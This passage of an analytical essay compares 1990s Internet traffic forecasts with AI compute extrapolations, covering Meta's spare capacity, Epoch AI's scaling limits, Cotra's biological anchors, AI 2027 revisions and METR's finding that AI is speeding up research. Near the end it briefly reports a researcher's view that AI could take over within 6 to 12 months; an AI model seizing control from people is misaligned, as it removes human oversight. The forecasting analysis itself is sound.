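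Zuckerberg had already told shareholders in May that Meta might sell capacity if it turned out to have overbuilt, according to TechRadar. But he also said that companies approached Meta almost every week, some wanting to buy compute "at some premium to what we've bought it at" (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). If buyers really were offering more than Meta had paid, the market was short of compute at the time. However, Zuckerberg had an interest in reporting such offers because he was defending a very large construction budget.

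Meta was also still buying compute from others. It had agreed in March to buy $27 billion worth from the cloud company Nebius over five years, and in April it added about $21 billion to its contracts with another, CoreWeave (郑, 2026, *Meta拟出售云算力，引发AI算力过剩担忧*). A company with more compute than it could ever use would have little reason to sign such contracts, though it might want to if it expected a shortage later or thought it could resell the capacity at a profit.

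A simpler explanation is weak demand for Meta's own products. Сизов (2026), in *Meta прагне перетворити надлишкові потужності штучного інтелекту на гроші*, notes that Meta, unlike Google and OpenAI, had not seen much demand for its AI models and services. It could therefore have spare chips while companies with more popular products were short of them. Fiber capacity was also unevenly spread. When TeleGeography gave the 3 percent figure, it added that many carriers were running out of bandwidth on certain parts of their networks.

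Investors reacted as though Meta's plan threatened its suppliers. On the day of the report, CoreWeave's shares fell about 14 percent and Nebius's 17 percent, while Meta's rose almost 9 percent. Nvidia lost only 1.25 percent, which suggests that investors did not fear a general glut, but the memory makers Micron and SanDisk each fell by more than 10 percent. Share price moves on a single day can fit many explanations.

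The evidence from mid-2026 therefore suggests a shortage of large, ready clusters rather than a general surplus, but it does not show how the market will look once the companies have built what they have announced. In 2026 Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon together planned about $700 billion in capital spending. Zuckerberg's stated strategy was to secure as much compute as possible first and decide later how to use it, much as O'Dell left it to the sales department to find uses for capacity.

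### What a glut would do to AI progress

Mistaking capacity for demand makes a traffic forecast wrong, because unused fiber carries no traffic. The same mistake may matter much less in a forecast of AI abilities, because compute is an input to AI research and a chip without paying customers can still train a model. Capacity is the right measure for forecasting how large a model somebody could train next year.

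Demand matters in the longer run because revenue, or the expectation of it, pays for the next round of chips. A glut would therefore probably help AI progress at first, by lowering rental prices, and slow it later, by reducing spending on new chips. Rental prices can fall within weeks, while chips already on order keep arriving. Undersea cables followed this pattern. In early 2003, when hardly anyone was announcing new cables, Laser Focus World still expected lit capacity to grow in most regions through 2004.

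The benefit of lower prices is limited. If the rental price halves, a developer with a fixed budget can buy twice as much training compute, but at the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, training compute doubles in 5.2 months anyway. A 70 percent fall, like the yearly fall in bandwidth prices, would buy 3.3 times as much, or about nine months of growth. If investors then stopped funding expansion for two years, the loss would be larger than the gain. Developers could reduce the loss by moving chips from serving users to training, or by buying capacity from bankrupt companies, but they can do each only once.

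Not every developer would get the lower price. Anthropic has committed to Colossus 1 until 2029, so unless it can renegotiate, it would keep paying shortage prices during a glut. Developers that own their chips would save nothing on them, and competition might force them to charge users less. Developers with cash and few long contracts would benefit most.

A fall in prices could reduce investment by making it harder to borrow. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026 with its chips as security, according to 研外之意. If rental prices fall, those chips will be worth less, and the company will find it harder to refinance its debt or borrow to buy more chips.

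Cheap capacity also speeds up growth only where a lack of capacity was limiting it. Odlyzko calculated that by 2002, carrying all US backbone traffic at market prices would have cost about $2 billion a year, out of a market for Internet connections, excluding homes, of about $15 billion. Most of the cost was in the local links to customers. Backbone prices had collapsed, yet traffic growth slowed over the next few years. A compute glut would do more for AI progress than cheap backbone capacity did for traffic if researchers have good experiments waiting for chips, and less if they lack ideas, data or time.

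### What would be left

Fiber keeps its value longer than chips, though fiber from the boom kept less of it than people often assume. Engineers designed cables to last 25 or 30 years, and a fiber can carry more data as the equipment at its ends improves. But some of the boom's fiber did not suit faster equipment, and carriers often found it cheaper to install a newer type. Much of the old capacity was still unused more than a decade after the boom began, according to Communications of the ACM, although companies installed 19 million miles of new fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000.

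The conduits may have been a better investment than the fiber. Carriers commonly buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that much of the fiber laid around 2000 never carried light, while some carriers later pulled better fiber through the empty conduits. He would have liked firmer data on this.

New equipment at the ends of a fiber can increase its capacity, but an AI chip's peak speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. Better software can get more out of the chip, but newer chips do more work for the same electricity and can make it obsolete within a few years. Old cables eventually became obsolete too. In 2002 the operators of TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, shut it down because a single channel on a new cable carried almost 18 times as much.

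Spare strands were also a small part of the cost of a fiber route, while Nvidia's equipment makes up well over half the cost of an AI data center, according to its chief executive's figures. The buildings, the cooling and above all the connection to the power grid would last. A company that bought a bankrupt data center five years after a crash could reuse them, as carriers reused the conduits, but it would have to replace most of the computing equipment.

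## Testing a growth rate against physical and financial limits

Refitting could not have revealed the problem with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. But a forecaster can also test a growth rate without further data on the trend, by projecting it several years ahead and comparing the result with a known quantity, such as the number of users or the money available.

### Odlyzko's refutation

Odlyzko ran this check on the claim that Internet traffic doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of 16^6, or almost 17 million, from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start, so the total would have reached about 240 million terabytes a month. Odlyzko generously assumed 500 million Internet users. Each would have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night.

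Most of those users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second. They typically went online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, or roughly 200 bits per second over the whole day. The claim therefore implied average traffic per user more than 7,000 times that of a typical home user. The gap was so large that Odlyzko did not need an accurate count of users.

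Coffman and Odlyzko repeated the calculation for the United States alone and got about 5 million bits per second for each of 150 million users. They thought doubling every four months was only slightly less absurd, but it gives about 80,000 bits per second per user, 64 times less. That is still nearly three times what a modem could carry running continuously.

Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but the claim still fails if the calculation starts after those years. Traffic was 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996. Doubling every three months for four years would have brought it to 98 million terabytes a month, or about 2 million bits per second for each US user.

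The check cannot settle smaller disagreements. The consulting firm RHK estimated that traffic was tripling each year. Over the same four years, that gives about 2,500 bits per second per US user, which is high but not impossible once offices and universities are included. Only traffic data could show whether traffic was tripling or doubling each year.

Some people defended the three-month doubling by saying it described capacity. At the end of 1994, the backbone had slightly more capacity than two coast-to-coast links of 45 megabits per second. Odlyzko calculated that multiplying this capacity by 17 million would have required more than 600,000 links of 2.5 gigabits per second, far more than all the existing fiber could carry.

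### What the modem trend could not date

The same arithmetic is less useful for forecasting. If the number of US modems had kept growing 60 percent a year, as it did in the late 1960s, there would have been 200 billion by the end of 2000, or about 700 for every American. A forecaster in 1970 could have been certain that growth would slow before then, but could not have known when. At 60 percent a year, the country would have reached one modem per person around 1986. In fact, growth slowed in the 1970s, when very few people had a modem.

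Odlyzko was testing a claim about the past, so he could compare the traffic it implied with the modems people owned. The two were incompatible, so the claim was false. A limit on future growth shows only the latest date by which the growth rate must fall, and that date can change if someone finds a way around the limit.

A huge multiple doesn't show that a growth rate is implausible unless it is compared with physical and financial limits. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the number of pieces of mail delivered in the United States grew more than 50,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, at only 5.6 percent a year.

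### How Lohn and Musser's test fared

Lohn and Musser (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested the 3.4-month doubling against the cost of computing. The largest model that the trend predicted for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train at the price of renting Google's AI chips. By June 2026, the largest training run on the same trend would have cost more than the US gross domestic product.

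Cheaper chips would have made little difference. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by December 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Even with ten times as many chips as they estimated, that would happen only a year later, because at this rate compute grows tenfold in less than a year.

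They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. It had already broken by 2020, when GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. In 2025, Grok 4 used about a thousandth of the predicted amount. GPT-3 probably cost less than $5 million to train, so the trend broke long before it reached the limit they had calculated. The modem trend had also ended far short of its limit.

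They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on more compute, and reported doubts that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips. Their example of a large system used 4,480 chips. By February 2025, the Colossus 1 data center had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

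CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from a later study, correctly reported that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly than in the 2010s. It also suggested that demand for them was slowing, yet training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lohn and Musser had written that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly, and anyone who missed that qualification would have expected far too little growth.

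### Splitting growth into spending and cheaper computing

The current growth rate can be split into two parts. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 49 percent a year. Together they give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2,

or roughly the fivefold growth in training compute. Most of it comes from spending. Over five years, cheaper computing contributes a factor of about 7 and higher spending a factor of 525, so a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion now would have a successor costing $525 billion.

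That amount changes a lot with small changes in the rates. If compute grows exactly fivefold a year, the cost after five years is about $425 billion if chips' performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, and nearly $700 billion if it improves 35 percent, an estimate Epoch AI has used elsewhere. The 49 percent is also an average over a short period in which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

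Estimates of spending growth differ even more. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The table shows how the cost of a $1 billion run would grow at each rate.

| Years from now | Cost at 3.5-fold growth | Cost at 2.4-fold growth |
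|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | $43 billion | $14 billion |
| 4 | $150 billion | $33 billion |
| 5 | $525 billion | $80 billion |

The lower rate makes the cost look much more manageable, but it would support fivefold growth in compute only if computation per dollar about doubled every year, which is faster than chips have improved.

### Whether anyone could pay

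Companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though not in one model. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The research firm TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). A $525 billion training run would cost more than half of that total.

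The equipment would cost far more than the run, because estimates of training cost usually include only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses. If chips last four years and the run takes nine months, somebody would first have to buy about $2.8 trillion of equipment. The developer would also need compute for experiments.

Investment may grow as well, but forecasts of it diverge quickly. TrendForce expected the nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60 percent more than the year before. The average analyst forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* levels off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low, so this one may level off only because analysts are reluctant to predict growth several years ahead.

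If investment leveled off at $1.2 trillion, the cost of a single training run, growing 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, would exceed it in less than six years. If investment instead grew 60 percent a year from $1 trillion, the cost of a run would take almost nine years to match it. By then, investment would be about $63 trillion a year, more than half of what the world economy now produces. Spending on training therefore cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for nine years unless the economy also grows enormously.

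Companies could run short of cash much sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap, so this limit depends on how much risk investors will accept.

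### How long a training run can last

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a shorter run can start later and use better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length, a run produces a worse model than a shorter one would.

Suppose a company has fixed a model's release date and must decide how many years, L, to train it. A larger L gives more training time, but the chips and algorithms are L years old when the model comes out. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. The value of the run is then proportional to

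L × 4.05^(−L).

This is highest when the run length L is 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.715 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run. On the current trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by training one model across several data centers, but both would cost more. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, spending per day of training rises only 2.5-fold a year while runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, but it rises the full 3.5-fold once their length is fixed.

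### The leading developers' share of all compute

A developer can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the paper's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five.

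The two companies would reach the limit sooner if the world's total computing power grew more slowly. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world total came to grow at that rate while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would need the entire total in less than three and a half years. They could not get all of it, because Google and Meta have their own uses for their chips and many other chips are under long contracts.

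After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the industry. Even if chips improved 49 percent a year, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year for total compute to quadruple annually. Epoch AI notes that AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of gross world product, and thinks it could grow that fast only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

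Training compute could grow faster than a company's total compute for some time, because final training runs use only a small part of the total. Suppose a run starts with a tenth of a developer's research compute, and the research compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The run could grow fivefold a year for a little over three years before it used all of the research compute, leaving a shrinking share for experiments.

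### Epoch AI's 2024 study of power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if companies would pay for it, and that power was likely to be the first limit.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, and all of them together needed up to about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about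 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

The study made a similar estimate for each of the other limits.

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
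| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within and between chips | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The ranges are wide, but fast growth can cover them in a fairly short time. The estimates for power across several sites differ by a factor of 100, and training compute growing fivefold a year increases by that much in just under three years.

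So far the forecast has held up well. From Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, fourfold annual growth would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Nine months of 8-bit training there at 40 percent utilization would give about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, a third of the 2 × 10^29 forecast for 2030. Meta still has to finish the site on time, and it may never use all of it for one model.

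The study may have underestimated how fast AI data centers would get power. Its central estimate had US capacity for AI growing from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 in mid-2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed in a later study of power demand, US capacity is already at least 10 gigawatts.

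Power is still a serious constraint. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, draws on an International Energy Agency report and calls grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centers' power demand is growing 19 percent a year while the grid is growing 2 percent.

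Those percentages apply to very different totals. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI put average use by US data centers at about 20 gigawatts and average US power generation at 477 gigawatts. Growth of 19 percent would add less than 4 gigawatts to data center use in a year, while growth of 2 percent would add more than 9 gigawatts to generation. At these rates, the yearly increase in data center use would not match the yearly increase in generation until around 2030. But other customers want more power too, and a new data center needs it at a particular place by a particular date.

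Arshad reports that technology companies are responding by building their own gas plants. They can afford expensive electricity because energy is a small part of the cost of developing a leading model, only 2 to 6 percent according to Cottier and colleagues.

Chips and finished data centers are scarce as well. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Samsung profits from high memory prices, but Microsoft, which pays them, also said that demand exceeded supply.

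### Why the date keeps moving

Larger projects take longer to build, which could slow growth before money or power runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in stages and wait to see returns from each. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A very large data center takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

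Later evidence suggests that companies can shorten some of these delays. The article forecast Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI's current estimate. It also assumed OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company later planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Neither disproves the argument, because the longest delays come from new chip factories, which the industry would need only at a much larger scale.

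Substitute technologies have raised such limits before. A planner in 1995 who calculated a cable's maximum capacity by assuming eight channels per fiber would have been too low by a factor of ten a few years later, when manufacturers sold equipment that could carry 80 channels.

Growth can also continue after it reaches a limit. If spending on new chips stopped rising, companies would still add to their stock every year and replace old chips with better ones. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Flat spending would produce a similar growth rate, since chips that improve 49 percent a year take four years to deliver a fivefold increase in compute.

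## How errors about compute carry into AI timelines

The simplest compute-based timeline assumes that AI will reach some ability once a developer can train a model with enough compute. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = log(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

Suppose an ability requires a thousand times as much compute as the largest training run so far. The wait would be 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year, 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold, and 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold.

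When growth is exponential, the time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of that level, so a wrong growth rate distorts a date much less than it distorts a quantity. Someone who believed that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days would have expected it to grow a thousandfold in 2.7 years, while at one doubling a year it takes ten. Their estimate of the time would have been wrong by a factor of less than four, but their forecast of traffic after five years would have been nearly 10,000 times too high.

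An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date for reaching a compute threshold by the same amount, however far away the threshold is. If the largest run used a third of the compute that forecasters think it did, fivefold annual growth makes up the difference in about eight months. Mistaking capacity for use can cause a larger error. A forecaster who assumes all of a company's announced chips are in use, when the company gets only 7 percent of that computing, puts the date about 20 months too early at fivefold annual growth. At 1.5-fold annual growth, the same mistake puts it six and a half years too early.

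### Adding better algorithms

Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, which Epoch AI estimates at about threefold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take under three assumptions.

| Yearly growth in compute | Compute alone | Algorithms always improve threefold a year | Algorithmic progress slows along with compute |
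|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 years | 4.6 years | 10.1 years |

Slowing compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year adds almost 13 years to a timeline based on compute alone, but only two if algorithms keep improving threefold a year even as compute slows.

That may be too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The last column assumes that the logarithm of algorithmic progress falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute growth. Under that assumption, the slowdown adds seven and a half years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as depending on compute in the same way, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of task length. If that model is right, limits on money, power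 and construction time matter a great deal to timelines.

### Cotra's threshold

The required compute is usually less certain than the growth rate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She put the most weight on comparisons with the human brain, for which she used the formula

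training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K and α describe how the amount of training data needed grows with the model's size. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether a change improved the model.

Cotra centered F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so raising H alone from one second to one year raises her median requirement from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38.

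At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes ten years to cross that range. By comparison, moving from the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, fourfold a year, to the high end, sixfold, only shortens the time for a thousandfold increase from 5.0 years to 3.9. But that interval describes past growth, and future growth could easily fall outside it.

Cotra's full estimate was wider still, because she also considered anchors such as the computation done by evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her probability across the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. It also notes that she spent most of her time on this threshold and relatively little on hardware prices, spending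 and algorithms, which determine the growth rate.

### Cotra's growth rate

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly in the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of her inputs with Epoch AI's data. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. She also expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent.

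The 30 percent came mainly from a study of six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. In that period, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra wrote that she used this and similar results as "anchoring points" and then adjusted toward slower progress, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

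Cotra anchored on an unrepresentative rate, which made her forecast too slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, and using the classifiers' 68 percent without her adjustment gives 18. The adjustment therefore added between three and four years, and the unrepresentative task added about five. Her published median, in the 2050s, was later than all of these dates, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

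She gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had warned that her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

Cotra's threshold has held up better, though it is harder to check. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the very short and very long horizons were both wrong and roughly canceled out, but he admits that this may have been luck. He also co-wrote a well-known scenario with much earlier dates than Cotra's, so he is not a neutral judge of whether her dates were too late.

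Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* includes another criticism, from reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain by comparing technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they improve about 3.5 billion-fold in 20 years, so an estimate that ignores their current state could be badly wrong.

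### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an AI takeoff in 2027. Its authors considered that the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were later. In the accompanying compute forecast, Dean projected that the world's compute stock would grow about 2.3-fold a year from 2024 to 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so it initially grew faster than Dean's average rate.

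AI progress as a whole was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

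The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The graders themselves estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17 percent of the prediction. Revenue was at 80 percent, though one of the graders replied that it had since passed the prediction. In early 2026, a good forecast of compute therefore did little to predict uplift, the outcome that mattered most to the scenario.

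The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its dates several times, usually for reasons other than the growth of compute. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when AI would write code better than the best humans. A month later, Lifland lengthened his timeline in response to feedback on the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced that model in December, reports that changes in modeling had moved the forecasters' views more than new evidence had.

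In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because AI was handling longer tasks sooner than expected. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Over the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the training compute of leading language models stayed near fivefold a year.

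The AI Futures Project's model runs on effective compute but uses other evidence to set the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they had inferred the threshold from the length of task an automated coder should be able to complete. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. By August they preferred to use coding uplift, extrapolating how long the extra speed engineers get from AI takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the extra speed is 0.5.

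Total revenue can also mislead, because it combines companies growing at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, just as total telecom traffic growth sped up when Internet traffic caught up with voice traffic. The total's growth rate would level off at about tenfold a year unless Anthropic itself grew faster.

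### The telecom argument, premise by premise

The comparison with telecom suggests an argument that AI timelines are too short:

1. Extrapolations of Internet traffic failed because forecasters anchored on an unrepresentative rate, relied on interested sources and mistook capacity for demand.
2. Extrapolations of AI compute share these errors.
3. AI timelines depend on extrapolations of compute.
4. Therefore, AI timelines are too short.

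The account of the traffic forecasts is right about the 100-day claim, but not about every forecast. Coffman and Odlyzko made none of these errors in 2001, yet their forecast was still two to four times too high after six years. At that period's growth rate of 53 percent a year, traffic would take 1.6 to 3.3 more years to reach the level they forecast. It would take at least 27 more years to reach the level in a forecast based on the 100-day claim. An AI timeline that is off by two or three years because growth slowed is a much smaller problem than one never based on a real growth rate.

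Some extrapolations of AI compute repeat the errors of the 1990s Internet traffic forecasts. OpenAI's 2018 estimate covered an unrepresentative five years, and later articles applied it to all of AI. Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate is sounder because it covers many models from several companies, measures the compute used in finished training runs, and comes from an organization that sells neither chips nor models. Limits on money, power or construction speed could still slow that growth, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, but these limits have little to do with the errors of the 1990s.

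The claim that timelines depend on compute extrapolations fits Cotra's report well. It fits the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts much less well.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI that helps with research. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

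The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

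Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 gives about the same result. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They now put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

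Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only an even chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

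The simpler methods behind these dates extrapolate AI's research ability, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and the share of research tasks it does at Anthropic. Most results fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. None of these methods starts from a growth rate for training compute.

At the 15-fold growth in effective compute used earlier, a thousandfold gap takes 2.6 years to close. If progress stayed 1.7 times as fast, it would take 1.5 years. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold and algorithms kept improving, it would take 3.4 years. With both changes, it would take 2.0 years, which is still less than the original 2.6. A forecaster could therefore greatly overestimate compute growth and still predict too late a date by missing the speedup in progress.

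Compute still matters because AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips could still become one later.

The new forecasts also deserve the same suspicion as the old traffic figures. They depend heavily on about a year of data from one company, compared with a baseline of only 19 months. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied the data and removed much of the key evidence from the published report. The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, which are only part of research. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The 100-day claim similarly lost its qualifications as people repeated it.

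Other forecasters shortened their timelines too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He notes that many skeptics remain. He describes these revisions as responses to METR's report, so treating each as separate evidence would count the same report several times.

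### METR's task-length trend

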